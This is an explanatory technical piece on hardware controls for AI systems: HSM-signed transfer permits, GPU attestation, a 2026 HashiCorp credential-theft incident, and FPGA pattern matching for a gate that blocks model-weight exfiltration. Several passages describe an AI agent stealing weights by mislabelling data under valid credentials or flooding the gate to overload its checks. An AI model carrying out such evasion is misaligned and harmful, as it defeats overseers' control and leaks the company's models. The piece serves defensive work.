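The signed root fixes what the log contained when the HSM signed it. It can't reveal an event that the FPGA never reported. A dishonest company could also keep two logs, have the HSM sign both roots, and show each auditor a different log and its root. The auditors can catch this by comparing the roots they received. They should also ask for proof that the log behind each new root extends the previous log, which takes a similarly small number of hashes.

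### From a fused key to a verifier's decision

Signatures can also show what software a device has loaded. Nvidia's confidential computing feature for its GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models, is a good example because it is commercially available and outsiders have studied it. It extends a TEE from the main processor (CPU) to the GPU, so that the machine's owner can't read or alter a customer's work. The steps below follow *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) and Nvidia's own account, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

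1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique private key into the chip's fuses and issues a certificate for the matching public key.

2. At power-on, several small processors on the GPU start in sequence. Each loads its firmware only if the firmware has a valid signature from Nvidia. This is secure boot.

3. The GPU combines its fused secret with hashes of its firmware to produce a second key pair, the attestation key. The fused key signs a certificate for it.

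4. Nvidia's driver, which runs on the CPU, agrees on session keys with the GPU so that the two can exchange encrypted data.

5. A verifier checks a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate has lost its validity.

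6. The GPU returns a report signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 records with hashes of components such as firmware and settings, and it includes the verifier's nonce.

7. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes and signs. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU. If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready, and only then can it run the customer's programs.

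Secure boot stops the GPU from running firmware that Nvidia never signed, but a remote customer can't see that this happened. Attestation gives the customer evidence and also lets them reject firmware that secure boot allows, such as a signed version with a known flaw. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the driver and firmware versions among a verifier's results, along with whether the nonce and the hashes matched.

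Nvidia supplies the fused key, the firmware signatures, the root certificate and the reference values. Anyone who relies on the result therefore has to trust Nvidia at nearly every step, and to trust that nobody has extracted an attestation key and used it to sign false reports. A cloud customer may be comfortable with this, but a government that suspects Nvidia of cooperating with a rival state probably wouldn't be.

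### Why the GPU's report is not enough

The GPU can't provide this protection alone. Nvidia requires a CPU that supports Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. Both create a confidential virtual machine, a virtual computer whose memory the host can't read. The customer's program and Nvidia's driver run inside it. *C8s* (2026), which describes a way to run confidential workloads across many servers, calls the CPU the "attestation trust anchor" in such a system.

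Nvidia's attestation doesn't directly check the driver that runs on the CPU. The GPU's report includes "driver" measurements, and a user on Nvidia's developer forum expected them to cover that driver, but verification still passed after the user loaded a modified one. A reply in the thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, explained that the measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU.

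The driver takes part in the key exchange, so a malicious driver could leak the session keys while the GPU passed every test. The customer therefore also needs a report from the CPU that covers the virtual machine's software, including the driver. Intel also considers attesting the CPU and GPU together more secure than attesting the GPU alone.

Valid reports from a CPU and a GPU don't prove that the two are in the same machine. An attacker could pair a genuine report from a clean CPU with one from a GPU somewhere else. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a draft internet standard, covers systems in Microsoft's Azure cloud where the verifier must establish that the CPU, virtual machine and GPUs are cryptographically bound together. The customer releases secrets to them only after this check.

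Attestation can control what a machine runs if the machine must pass it to receive a secret. In the running example, the company could encrypt its model's weights and have the HSM release the decryption key only to a machine with two matching reports. A machine with the wrong software then couldn't decrypt the weights to run the model. After releasing the key, though, the HSM can't take it back.

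### What independent researchers could inspect

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, examined confidential computing on Nvidia's H100. Part of Nvidia's driver is open source, so they could modify it and record its communication with the GPU. The GPU's firmware is closed, so they had to infer what it does from these recordings, Nvidia's patents, and remarks by Nvidia's engineers, which sometimes conflicted. For instance, an Nvidia talk and the patents differed on which of the chip's processors handles attestation.

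In one experiment, Gu and colleagues acted as a hostile host and tried to read the GPU's control registers at about 4.2 million addresses. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 addresses still returned other values. The researchers couldn't tell whether these values matter because Nvidia hasn't published what the registers do.

The researchers also traced six paths that carry data between the CPU and the GPU. On the path for control commands, the GPU and driver encrypted the commands but left most of the surrounding metadata readable. An attacker on the host could see when commands ran and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. On another path, the duration of large transfers depended on their size, which could reveal how much data was moving. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

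Gu and colleagues are least certain about CUDA, Nvidia's platform for GPU programs, which handles the customer's data and the model's weights. The relevant software is closed, so they could only describe how it ought to protect the data. They found no theft of weights or prompts, but the CUDA path, where theft would matter most, was the one they could examine least.

The tests used a single GPU, but large models need several. In the H100's generation, Nvidia's eight-GPU mode leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts this traffic, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also describes.

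Nvidia designed the feature to protect a customer from whoever runs the machine, which isn't quite what an AI control system needs. Its threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, which matters a great deal if the operator is the suspect. It also doesn't prevent the host from cutting the GPU off, though this is harmless for an off switch. Full confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters because they could reveal a customer's activity, so a regulator couldn't use them to monitor training.

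### Signed, loaded and safe

People often treat a valid signature or attestation report as evidence that a system behaved well. The table separates three claims.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What must also be true | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This key signed" | A signature that passes the check | Nobody else has the private key | Who asked for the signature, and why |
| "This code was loaded" | An attestation report that matches the reference values | The device's keys are secret and its start-up code works correctly | Whether the code has flaws, and what it did afterwards |
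| "This action was safe" | A judgement about the action and its effects | The judge has accurate information and sound criteria | Effects that nobody foresaw |

Attestation is weak evidence about behaviour because the hashes usually describe software at start-up. If an attacker later exploits a bug and takes over the running program, those hashes stay the same. The evidence is even weaker for an AI agent, because the same approved program and weights can summarise a contract or delete a database, depending on the instructions the agent receives.

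Suppose an agent with valid credentials wants to send the model's weights to an outsider. It splits off the first 50 gigabytes, labels them "results" and requests a permit for a storage address that looks like a customer's. If the rules don't flag the address, the request passes every step. The HSM authenticates the account, confirms that the size is within the limit, and correctly hashes, signs and records the permit. The signature then passes the gate's check, and the private key never leaves the HSM.

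Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of someone who shouldn't have it. A better enclosure or a higher FIPS level wouldn't have helped the company.

### The HashiCorp incident

On 5 December 2026, HashiCorp identified potentially malicious activity in the automated systems that build and test its software. According to its 7 December bulletin, *HCSEC-2026-64* (2026), the company was investigating possible access to credentials for building, signing and distributing that software, but had found no evidence of compromised releases. As a precaution, it restricted new releases, started replacing credentials and advised customers to temporarily avoid automated upgrades.

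Two of HashiCorp's own bot accounts on GitHub uploaded malicious code to 12 repositories in about six hours. Singh (2026) reconstructed the attack from GitHub's public logs in *Two HashiCorp Bots Pushed Secret-Stealing Code to 12 Repositories*. Nobody merged the code into a product, but the bots had write access, and uploading a new branch was enough to run the code with the repository's secrets. One malicious job, named "docs-check", was designed to always appear to succeed.

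The logs show that the attacker's servers received secrets from four repositories. In a fifth, the malicious code packed release keys and credentials for HashiCorp's signing service, Signore, into downloadable files. Aikido's *Stolen HashiCorp release keys put Terraform and Vault users at risk*, the first public report, reported six or more affected repositories. The counts differ at least partly because Singh separately lists the cases where secrets went into files or logs.

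Some defences worked. Otto (2026), in *HashiCorp restricts new software releases after credential theft in its build systems*, reported that HashiCorp's internal secrets server refused connections from GitHub's machines and that Amazon rejected attempts to take on the company's cloud roles. But the researchers warned that a valid signature alone wouldn't prove that HashiCorp software was genuine until the company had replaced its credentials.

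The incident in HashiCorp's bulletin shows how an attacker could get into a position to misuse an HSM. Someone with working credentials for a signing service can request signatures without seeing the key. The bulletin doesn't mention an HSM or a forged signature, so the incident isn't a confirmed case of HSM misuse.

An earlier incident shows why it matters to keep the signing key out of attackers' reach. In 2021, attackers tampered with a tool made by Codecov that ran in some of HashiCorp's build systems. The private key HashiCorp used to sign releases was among the secrets in those systems, according to *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021). The attackers' access began on 31 January, and HashiCorp announced the key's replacement on 22 April, so a thief could have had a working key for up to 81 days. HashiCorp found no sign that anyone had used the key, but it still had to re-sign existing releases and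 publish new versions of Terraform, its infrastructure program, because Terraform automatically checked downloads with the old public key.

If the key had been in an HSM, HashiCorp could have revoked the stolen credentials and checked the audit records to see what the thief had signed. It would still have had to make customers' software reject the thief's signatures. If the "release keys" in the 2026 files are private signing keys, HashiCorp has the same problem it had in 2021.

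### Ways to stop a bad request

If a signing service requires two release managers to approve each request, stolen bot credentials can't produce a signature by themselves. This quorum would probably be the best single defence against an attack like the one on HashiCorp, and software releases are rare enough to make it practical. But if an attacker alters the program during the build, both managers will approve the altered version without realising it. They can guard against this by building the program on a separate system and comparing the hashes, provided that the same source code always produces an identical file.

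Rate limits do little for software releases, since an attacker may need only one bad signature. They are more useful for permits, but they should cap the total data sent, not just the number of permits. At 50 gigabytes per permit, a limit of 200 permits a day allows 10 terabytes, or ten copies of a one-terabyte model. The company could instead cap the data sent to all new addresses combined at 100 gigabytes a day. Sending out a full copy of the model would then take ten days, which gives staff a reasonable chance to notice. The HSM should keep the running total, because an intruder could reset one kept on the server.

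An independent display guards against a server that shows the approver one permit and sends the HSM another. The approver reads the permit on a small screen attached to the HSM, or on a separate device that signs the approval, and the HSM signs exactly what the screen showed. This works well for a permit with a size, an address and an expiry time, but badly for a model or a program, because the screen can show little more than a name and a 64-character hash. Even with permits, a tired approver may miss one changed letter in an address, so the screen should show the customer's name from a list that the server can't edit.

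Public logs make it harder to misuse signatures secretly. Suppose customers' software accepts a release only with proof that its signature is in a public Merkle log. A thief who obtains a signature then has to publish it before using it, and HashiCorp can watch the log for releases it didn't make. The AI company could set up its gate in the same way, but have its auditors run the log privately, since the company may not want to publish its customers' addresses. For a log of 10 million entries, the gate would check at most 24 extra hashes.

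A log lets the company detect misuse but doesn't prevent it, and 50 gigabytes pass through the gate in four seconds. The company could make permits for new addresses take effect an hour after they appear in the log, though each new customer would then have to wait an hour. Somebody would have to check the new entries within that hour, and should compare them with the customers' contracts rather than the server's list of jobs, which an intruder could have edited.

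## How an FPGA matches patterns at network speed

The gate in the running example can stop a forbidden transfer only if it keeps up with the link. At 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), the smallest Ethernet packets can arrive every 6.7 nanoseconds. A 3 GHz processor core completes about 20 clock cycles in that time, and one fetch from main memory usually takes well over 100 cycles. An FPGA can keep up because it makes thousands of comparisons at once, but the patterns have to fit on the chip.

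### Why a circuit's delay is predictable

A program that checks packets on a CPU shares the cores, caches and memory with the operating system and other programs. One packet may go straight through, while the next waits for the core to handle an interrupt or fetch data that another program pushed out of the cache. If the program checks rules one after another, doubling the number of rules also roughly doubles the checking time.

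In an FPGA, every check can have its own circuit. The chip's logic consists mainly of lookup tables (LUTs) and flip-flops. A LUT can typically compute any function of six input bits, and a flip-flop stores one bit from one clock cycle to the next. A circuit that nothing else uses takes the same number of cycles every time.

*A High-Throughput FPGA Architecture for Real-Time TCP-SYN Scan Detection* (Saeed, Fahad and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for port scans, in which an attacker probes many machines for open services. Popular scanning programs leave fingerprints in packet headers, such as a field that always holds the same number. Comparing a 16-bit field with a fixed number takes at most four LUTs. Three check up to six bits each, and the fourth combines their results.

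The researchers gave each of 18 known fingerprints its own circuit. All 18 circuits run at the same time and produce results after two clock cycles, or 10 nanoseconds at 200 MHz. Adding a fingerprint uses more of the chip but adds no delay, and the design still met its timing target with 2,000 fingerprints. In eight hours of traffic from a university department, the hardware flagged 113 of 396,528 connection requests, and a software version of the same rules gave identical results. This confirms that the circuit follows the rules, though the rules may miss other scanners.

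The delay is predictable only when the work per packet is fixed. It varies more if the design uses memory outside the chip or makes packets queue for a shared unit. *Rosebud* (2022), which describes a framework for building FPGA network devices, reports a short but variable added delay of 0.7 to 7 microseconds at about 200 Gbit/s.

### Width times clock

A circuit's throughput is the number of bits it accepts per clock cycle multiplied by the clock frequency. At 512 bits per cycle and 200 MHz, it handles 102.4 Gbit/s, just enough for the link in the running example.

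Delay is separate from throughput. Designers usually split the work into a pipeline, where, as on an assembly line, each stage does its part in one cycle, passes the result on and accepts the next piece of data. With 20 stages of 5 nanoseconds each, a piece of data leaves the pipeline 100 nanoseconds after it enters. The throughput is still 102.4 Gbit/s, because a new 64-byte piece enters every 5 nanoseconds.

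A 65-byte packet takes two cycles, or 10 nanoseconds, because it fills one 64-byte piece and puts a single byte in the next. Packets of this size can arrive every 6.8 nanoseconds, so a practical design needs a faster clock, a wider data path, or a way for two packets to share one piece.

Searching the contents of packets is harder to pipeline than checking headers, because what a matcher does with one byte depends on the bytes before it. A matcher that reads one byte per cycle at 200 MHz handles only 1.6 Gbit/s. It could read two bytes per cycle, but it would then have to handle 65,536 possible inputs instead of 256. The usual alternative is to run 64 copies of the matcher on different packets.

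Copying makes the size of each matcher very important, because saving one LUT per copy saves 64 overall. *Automata Size Reduction by Procedure Finding* (2024) calls size a "critical bottleneck" for FPGA designs and offers a new way to shrink matchers, but existing FPGA designs would have to change to use it.

### A packet's route through the gate

**Parsing.** Most file transfers use a protocol called TCP. The headers of an ordinary TCP packet take up 54 bytes, so they all arrive in the first 64-byte piece. The parser extracts the addresses and port numbers, and the gate looks for a permit that covers them. If there is none, the gate can drop the packet without searching its contents.

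**Reassembly.** TCP divides a stream of data into packets, which may arrive out of order. Suppose the company has planted the text "MODEL-WEIGHTS" in its weight files and the gate searches for it. One packet might end with "MODEL-WE" and the next begin with "IGHTS". To find the text, the gate has to put the packets in order and store how much of the text it has matched so far on each connection. A sender could also transmit the same part of a stream twice with different contents, so the gate should forward only the version it inspected.

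The matcher searches the ordered bytes for every pattern at once. It can't read encrypted traffic, so companies often place such detectors after the point of decryption.

The gate holds the packet in a buffer until the verdict is ready. The buffer must be as large as the delay multiplied by the data rate, plus room for the packet itself. At 100 Gbit/s, a delay of 100 nanoseconds requires 1,250 bytes, 10 microseconds requires 125 kilobytes, and 200 milliseconds would require 2.5 gigabytes.

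When the gate drops a packet, the sender's TCP software retransmits it, so the gate should record the match and block the rest of the connection. The gate can't retrieve packets it has already forwarded. In the example, the first half of the planted text and everything sent before it have already left by the time the second half triggers the match.

### Three ways to find four words

*A Survey on Deep Packet Inspection for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) uses the words "he", "she", "his" and "her" as an example of a small pattern set. Three kinds of machine can search for them.

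A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is always in exactly one state, which records the longest stretch of the most recent text that could start a pattern. These words need nine states: nothing, "h", "he", "her", "hi", "his", "s", "sh" and "she". A table gives the next state for every combination of current state and incoming byte. It has 9 × 256 = 2,304 entries and, at 4 bits per entry, takes up 1,152 bytes.

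A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) can be in several states at once, and an FPGA can represent each state with one flip-flop. The flip-flop for "sh" turns on if the one for "s" was on in the previous cycle and the current byte is "h". The "nothing" state is always active because a new match can begin anywhere, so it doesn't need a flip-flop, and the circuit needs only eight. The circuit also needs a few LUTs to recognise the five letters and combine the signals, but it doesn't need a table.

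Here is how the two machines process the word "ushers".

| Byte | DFA state | NFA flip-flops that are on | Words found |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | nothing | none | none |
| s | s | s | none |
| h | sh | sh, h | none |
| e | she | she, he | she, he |
| r | her | her | her |
| s | s | s | none |

Because "she" ends in "he", the DFA's designer can mark the single state reached after the "e" as a match for both words.

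The Aho-Corasick method builds a machine that searches for many fixed strings. It starts with a tree of the patterns' beginnings, which gives the same nine states. Each state except "nothing" gets a failure link to the longest other state that its text ends with. The state "she" links to "he", "sh" links to "h", "his" links to "s", and the rest link to "nothing".

When the machine reaches "she" in "ushers" and reads "r", it finds that no pattern starts with "sher". It follows the failure link to "he", and from there the "r" leads to "her". This version stores eight forward moves and eight failure links instead of 2,304 table entries, but one byte may require several steps. A designer who needs a fixed time per byte can follow all the links in advance and store the results, which produces the DFA table above.

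### Memory, logic and updates

For fixed strings, the number of DFA states is at most the total length of the patterns plus one. Many real rules are regular expressions, which can also contain wildcards, alternatives and repetitions. These features can make a DFA enormous.

To match a "k", then any 20 bytes, then an "e", an NFA needs 22 flip-flops. A DFA has to remember which of the last 21 bytes were "k", because each of them could begin a match, and there are 2^21 (about 2.1 million) possibilities. *Software-Hardware Codesign for Efficient In-Memory Regular Pattern Matching* (Kong, Le Glaunec and colleagues, 2022) reports that most patterns in several sets of intrusion-detection rules contain such counts. Large counts also make NFAs large. A simple NFA needs 1,024 states to match something that repeats 1,024 times, while a 10-bit counter is sometimes enough.

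Češka, Havlena and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Packet Inspection in FPGAs via Approximate Nondeterministic Automata*, ran into this problem with real rules. They converted the spyware rules from Snort, a widely used open-source intrusion detector, into an NFA with 12,809 states. When they tried to build the equivalent DFA, the computer ran out of memory (32 gigabytes) after 616,000 states.

| | DFA table | Aho-Corasick with failure links | NFA circuit |
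|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable patterns | Strings and simple regular expressions | Fixed strings | Strings and regular expressions |
| Memory | An entry for every state and byte value | Forward moves and links only | Almost none |
| Logic | Little | Little | Grows with the patterns |
| Time per byte | One lookup | One or more lookups | One clock cycle |
| Saved state per connection | One state number | One state number | Every flip-flop |
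| Adding a pattern | Rebuild and reload the table | Rebuild and reload the table | Usually a new bitstream |

The gate must save the matching state of each connection it follows. If it follows 100,000 connections, a machine with 100,000 numbered states needs 17 bits per connection, or about 213 kilobytes in total. The spyware NFA would need 12,809 bits per connection, or about 160 megabytes in total. That is far more than a typical FPGA's fast on-chip memory can hold, so the gate would have to keep the saved states in slower memory and retrieve a connection's state whenever it switched to that connection.

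When the company discovers a new way to smuggle data out, it may need to add a pattern quickly. Saeed and colleagues' tool turns a one-line description of a fingerprint into a circuit, and they estimate that generating a new bitstream takes minutes. Larger designs can take hours.

One alternative is an overlay, a general-purpose matcher on the FPGA that accepts new patterns while it runs. This flexibility can make matching much slower. *Dryas* (2026) cites an overlay called Napoly, which fits 24,000 states on one chip but handles only 90 megabytes per second, less than 1% of what the link in the running example can carry. Reinhardt, a hardware matcher by Nam and colleagues (2022), also accepts new patterns without interrupting service.

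Easy updates also help intruders, because anyone who can write to the pattern table can delete "MODEL-WEIGHTS" without changing the bitstream. The company should therefore require the same three-of-five approval for changes to either the table or the bitstream.

### Bloom filters and the need for a second stage

A designer with 10,000 patterns can save memory by first running a simple test that rules out most of the traffic. One such test uses a Bloom filter, which is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a pattern, the designer applies several hash functions to it, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test a string, the circuit applies the same hash functions and checks the bits at the resulting positions. If any of them is 0, the string can't be one of the patterns. If all are 1, the string may be one of the patterns, or other patterns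 may have set the same bits.

With 16 bits per pattern, a filter for 10,000 patterns has 160,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes. If the filter uses 11 hash functions, adding all the patterns sets bits 110,000 times, with some bits set more than once. The chance that a given bit is still 0 is about *e*^(−110,000/160,000), or 50.3%, so about 49.7% of the bits are 1. A string that isn't in the set passes if all 11 of its bits are 1, which has a probability of 0.497^11, or about 0.046%.

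This error rate produces millions of false hits a second because a pattern can begin at any byte. A pipeline running at 102.4 Gbit/s has to test 12.8 billion positions a second, and 0.046% of these is about 5.9 million. A gate that closed at the first hit would normally shut within a microsecond of opening.

The filter therefore needs a second stage that compares each flagged string with the actual patterns. At 200 MHz, false hits occur about once every 34 cycles on average, so a single exact comparator with a short queue may be enough. A sender who knew the hash functions could flood the comparator with harmless strings chosen to trigger false hits. Secret random values in the hash functions make such strings harder to find.

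The filter also has to handle 704 memory reads per cycle, because it tests 64 positions with 11 hashes each. If each hash has its own small memory that can answer two reads per cycle, the designer needs 32 copies of the filter, which take up 640 kilobytes in total. All the strings in one filter must have the same length, so patterns of mixed lengths need either several filters or one that stores only the first few bytes of each pattern.

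An FPGA isn't automatically fast. *Efficient Wu-Manber Pattern Matching Hardware for Intrusion and Malware Detection* (Aldwairi, Flaifel and Mhaidat, 2020) describes a design that reached 216 megabits per second, using a Bloom filter to avoid unnecessary reads from a large table. The design moves one window along the data instead of testing many positions at once.

### The Brno system

Češka and colleagues, at Brno University of Technology, applied the same idea of a simple test followed by an exact one to regular expressions. They made smaller NFAs that match everything the originals match, plus some harmless traffic, which later stages filter out. One way to shrink an NFA is to remove states that ordinary packets rarely reach and treat any packet that would have reached them as a match.

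In the paper's worked example, a full matcher needs 1,000 LUTs, while an approximate matcher needs 200 and passes 20% of traffic. Each copy of either handles 6.4 Gbit/s, so a 100 Gbit/s link needs 16 copies. Using only full matchers takes 16,000 LUTs. Filtering the traffic first with 16 approximate matchers takes 3,200 LUTs, and the remaining 20 Gbit/s needs only four full matchers, for a total of 7,200 LUTs.

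The researchers then designed circuits for a large FPGA with 1.18 million LUTs. They expected to use at most 70% of these, because a fuller chip is too hard to wire up at the required speed. After subtracting the circuits that receive and forward packets, they had 737,000 LUTs for matching. They used about a million packets from a national internet provider to decide which states to remove.

| Rules | One full matcher | Full matchers only, 100 Gbit/s | Best design, 100 Gbit/s | Best design, 400 Gbit/s |
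|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snort backdoor rules | 3,695 LUTs | 236,000 | 50,000, exact | 186,000, exact |
| Snort spyware rules | about 78,000 LUTs | 5 million | 296,000, exact | 242,000, with under 4% of traffic left for software |
| Protocol identification | 27,650 LUTs | 1.8 million | 597,000, with 17% of traffic left for software | None reported |

Protocol identification did worst because ordinary packets often match its rules, so no filter can discard most of the traffic. The figures come from automated circuit design and recorded traffic, so they are weaker evidence than a live test at 400 Gbit/s.

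The savings also depend on traffic being ordinary. The researchers accept that the system can't keep up if most packets match, and they leave such floods to other defences. An AI agent that controls servers behind the gate could deliberately create a flood by sending packets that pass the first stage and overload the next. The gate should then drop or delay any packets it can't check, even if this interrupts the company's work, because forwarding them would give the agent a way through.

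### Pigasus and Fidas

*Achieving 100Gbps Intrusion Prevention on a Single Server* (Zhao, Sadok and colleagues, 2020) introduced Pigasus, which checks 100 Gbit/s of traffic against more than 10,000 rules and tracks more than 100,000 connections. In the paper's experiments, Pigasus needed one FPGA and an average of five CPU cores, and used 38 times less power than a CPU-only approach.

Earlier systems mostly used the CPU as the main processor and offloaded particular tasks to the FPGA. A blog post about the paper, also called *Achieving 100Gbps intrusion prevention on a single server* (2020), reports that string matching takes up the largest share of Snort's CPU time, but even an infinitely fast accelerator for it would raise throughput by only 85%, to 0.6 Gbit/s per core. At that rate, a 100 Gbit/s link would still need almost 170 cores. Pigasus therefore does the reassembly and string matching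 on the FPGA, and the CPU handles only the packets that may match a full rule.

Memory was the main constraint. The chip has 16 megabytes of fast memory, and a direct copy of Snort's string matcher would have needed about 25 megabytes. Pigasus uses 2 megabytes for string matching because small filters discard most positions first, which leaves less work for the larger tables. Only about 5% of packets reach the CPU.

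Reassembly has a fast path for packets that arrive in order and a slower one for new connections and out-of-order packets. The fast path handles 25 million packets a second, which is enough for 100 Gbit/s if packets average at least 500 bytes. A link at that speed can carry almost 149 million of the smallest packets a second. Ordinary traffic rarely consists mostly of such small packets, but an agent trying to overload the gate could send traffic that does.

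Other engineers have reused the design. The *Rosebud* team moved the Pigasus matcher to its own framework in less than a month, and crossroadsfpga's *Pigasus 2.0* is a later public version that is easier to customise and scale.

Fidas, which Alibaba's cloud division presented in 2022, runs both regular-expression matching and traffic classification on the FPGA. It emphasises rapid rule updates and balanced load in Alibaba's data centres. Classification would also be useful in the AI gate, because a stolen copy of a model may contain no recognisable text but will always be large.

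### Results at 200 to 400 Gbit/s

FPGA network cards have become much faster since Pigasus. *Enabling Time-Aware Priority Traffic Management over Distributed FPGA Nodes* (2025) describes an open FPGA platform, the Network Development Kit, that reaches 400 Gbit/s on some hardware. That figure is for moving packets, which is easier than searching their contents, and a matcher built on the platform would still need enough copies running in parallel to keep up.

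*SCENIC* (Ramhorst, Heer and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source 200 Gbit/s network card built on an AMD FPGA. The card's basic functions use 11.5% of the chip's LUTs, which leaves plenty of room for a matcher. At this speed, the card has 167 nanoseconds for each packet of about 4,200 bytes, or roughly 65 cycles of its 391 MHz clock. The researchers also used the card as a firewall, with FPGA circuits that track every connection and small processor cores that adjust the policy. Each data exchange with those cores takes about 0.3 microseconds, so they suit occasional decisions better than checks on every packet.

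SCENIC can replace one part of its circuitry in an average of 8 milliseconds while the rest of the chip keeps running. In the running example, 100 megabytes could pass in that time. The gate should therefore stop traffic during the change or keep the old matcher running until the new one is ready. When SCENIC replaces a circuit that controls network congestion, it keeps the old one running until the new one is ready.

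A learned classifier can be even smaller than a pattern matcher. *FSNIC* (O'Cuill, Li and colleagues, 2026) implements a small neural network in 846 LUTs, including the logic that gathers its input. The network classifies a connection in 6 nanoseconds, using the headers of eight of its packets. At 500 million packets a second, it could handle more than 300 Gbit/s of the smallest packets if the rest of the card kept up.

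The 6 nanoseconds don't include the wait for eight packets, which could carry 12 kilobytes of data. The researchers also tested the design in simulation with reconstructed traffic, and it missed about 7% of the attacks in one of the two data sets. The design seems more useful as an extra warning than as the gate's only check.

### How other hardware compares

CPUs are still the usual choice. Many detectors use Hyperscan (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2019), which splits each regular expression into plain strings and small automata that a CPU can process quickly. *Hyperflex* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) improved one of Hyperscan's components with instructions that operate on many values at once. Its best result was 8.89 Gbit/s, up to 2.27 times the speed of the previous version. The running example would need at least 12 such matchers in parallel, not counting reassembly.

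Liu and colleagues argue that companies rarely deploy special hardware for matching because it costs too much, has too little memory for large rule sets, and needs a redesign whenever the algorithm changes. These objections are strong for a company that wants to run 10,000 frequently changing rules on an ordinary network, but weaker for an AI gate, which may need only a few dozen patterns and must return a result for every packet.

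GPUs have plenty of computing power, but transferring packets to them takes time. Bellekens, Tachtatzis and Atkinson reported up to 8 Gbit/s in *A Highly-Efficient Memory-Compression Scheme for GPU-Accelerated Intrusion Detection Systems* (2017). Češka and colleagues cite GPU designs with a theoretical throughput of 100 to 150 Gbit/s, one of which reached only 25 Gbit/s in practice because of packet transfers. They put the delay of GPU designs at hundreds of milliseconds, compared with about 10 microseconds for their own design. Current GPUs would have far higher throughput than these older ones, but the delay would probably remain a problem because GPUs work efficiently only on large batches of packets.

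Programmable switches can handle more traffic than any of these devices, but they are built to process packet headers. Their pipelines have no loops, so a switch has to send a packet through repeatedly to search its contents. *Programmable Data Planes for Network Security* (2025) describes one system, DeeP4R, that removes a single byte on each pass. A full-size packet with 1,460 bytes of content would need 1,460 passes, each using capacity that other packets need. The survey reports that another system, PPS, searches for thousands of keywords at 10 to 100 Gbit/s and outperforms conventional FPGA designs. That advantage probably shrinks when the switch has to search whole packets.

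SmartNICs are network cards that can run their owner's programs. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (Kfoury, Choueiri and colleagues, 2024) describes cards that process packets with ordinary CPU cores (Nvidia's BlueField-2), a programmable pipeline like a switch's (AMD's Pensando), or an FPGA (AMD's SN1000). Nvidia and AMD sell cards that reach 400 Gbit/s, but a card with that rating can't necessarily run its owner's code on every packet at that speed. Ramhorst and colleagues point out that Nvidia's newer BlueField-3, for example, can't run custom congestion control packet by packet at full speed.

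A SmartNIC also usually sits inside a server, where the server's administrator can remove or reconfigure it. A separate box with an FPGA seems the better choice for the running example. The FPGA should search for a short list of fixed strings and do the exact second check on the same chip, so that no packet waits for a CPU. If the company later needs regular expressions that don't fit on the FPGA, the box can pass suspicious packets to a CPU, provided the gate holds them until the CPU has checked them.

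## What fast matching can and cannot detect in AI activity

The FPGA in the running example can easily find the planted text "MODEL-WEIGHTS" because it is a fixed string. But much of what an AI company wants to catch has no fixed form. An agent may request a permit it has no good reason to have, or staff may train a model they promised not to train, and every packet involved can still look normal.

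### Seven things to inspect

| Subject of the check | Suitable method | Question in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Destinations | Fixed list | Does a current permit cover this address? |
| Protocols | Fixed header patterns, or a learned classifier if encryption hides the application | Is this a file transfer or a phone call? |
| Command formats | Fixed rules | Does the permit request have every field, with a size within the limit? |
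| Known secrets | Fixed strings | Does the stream contain the planted text? |
| Data volume | A counter and a limit | Has this job sent more than 50 gigabytes? |
| Power use | Signal analysis or a learned classifier | Is the cluster training a model? |
| Meaning of text | A language model or a person | Does this request make sense for this customer? |

Encryption and rewording limit pattern matching, because a matcher finds only the patterns that somebody gave it.

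A classifier can sometimes identify an application without reading its data. *FENIX* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network switch with an FPGA on the same board, and neural networks trained only on packet lengths and the time between packets. The neural networks sorted encrypted traffic into seven types, such as chat, email and file transfer. They recognised over 99% of internet phone calls but only 63% to 86% of web browsing, depending on the neural network. A gate could use such a result to justify a closer look, but cutting connections on this basis would cause many mistakes.

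Counting bytes takes little computation and works on encrypted traffic, but it shows only how much data could have leaked. The company's model has to answer customers, and a compromised server could hide information about the weights in those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme that compares the answers with the model's expected behaviour and calculates an upper limit on the information they could hide. If a leak within that limit would take days or weeks, staff have a chance to intervene.

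Monitoring power use requires a separate meter but no access to data. Chips that train a model together alternate about once a second between heavy computation and communication, and the cluster's power use rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for tracking this rhythm as it drifts. In a simulation where the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The paper also cites an experiment that reached 97% accuracy with a probe on a GPU's power cables.

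The method detects a regular cycle, so other work with a similar cycle also triggers it. An inspector who judged each of the 288 five-minute windows in a day separately would get about three false alarms.

The meaning of a message is the hardest thing to judge. "Send the results to the new address" could be an ordinary instruction or part of a theft, depending on the file, the address and who wrote it. Telling which requires the job's history and the customer's contract, so the task suits a person or a language model on a separate machine.

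### When microseconds matter

An FPGA can return a verdict in about 100 nanoseconds. A large model takes roughly 30 milliseconds to produce a token (a piece of text about four characters long), which is 300,000 times as long. Sending a one-terabyte model over the 100 Gbit/s link takes 80 seconds.

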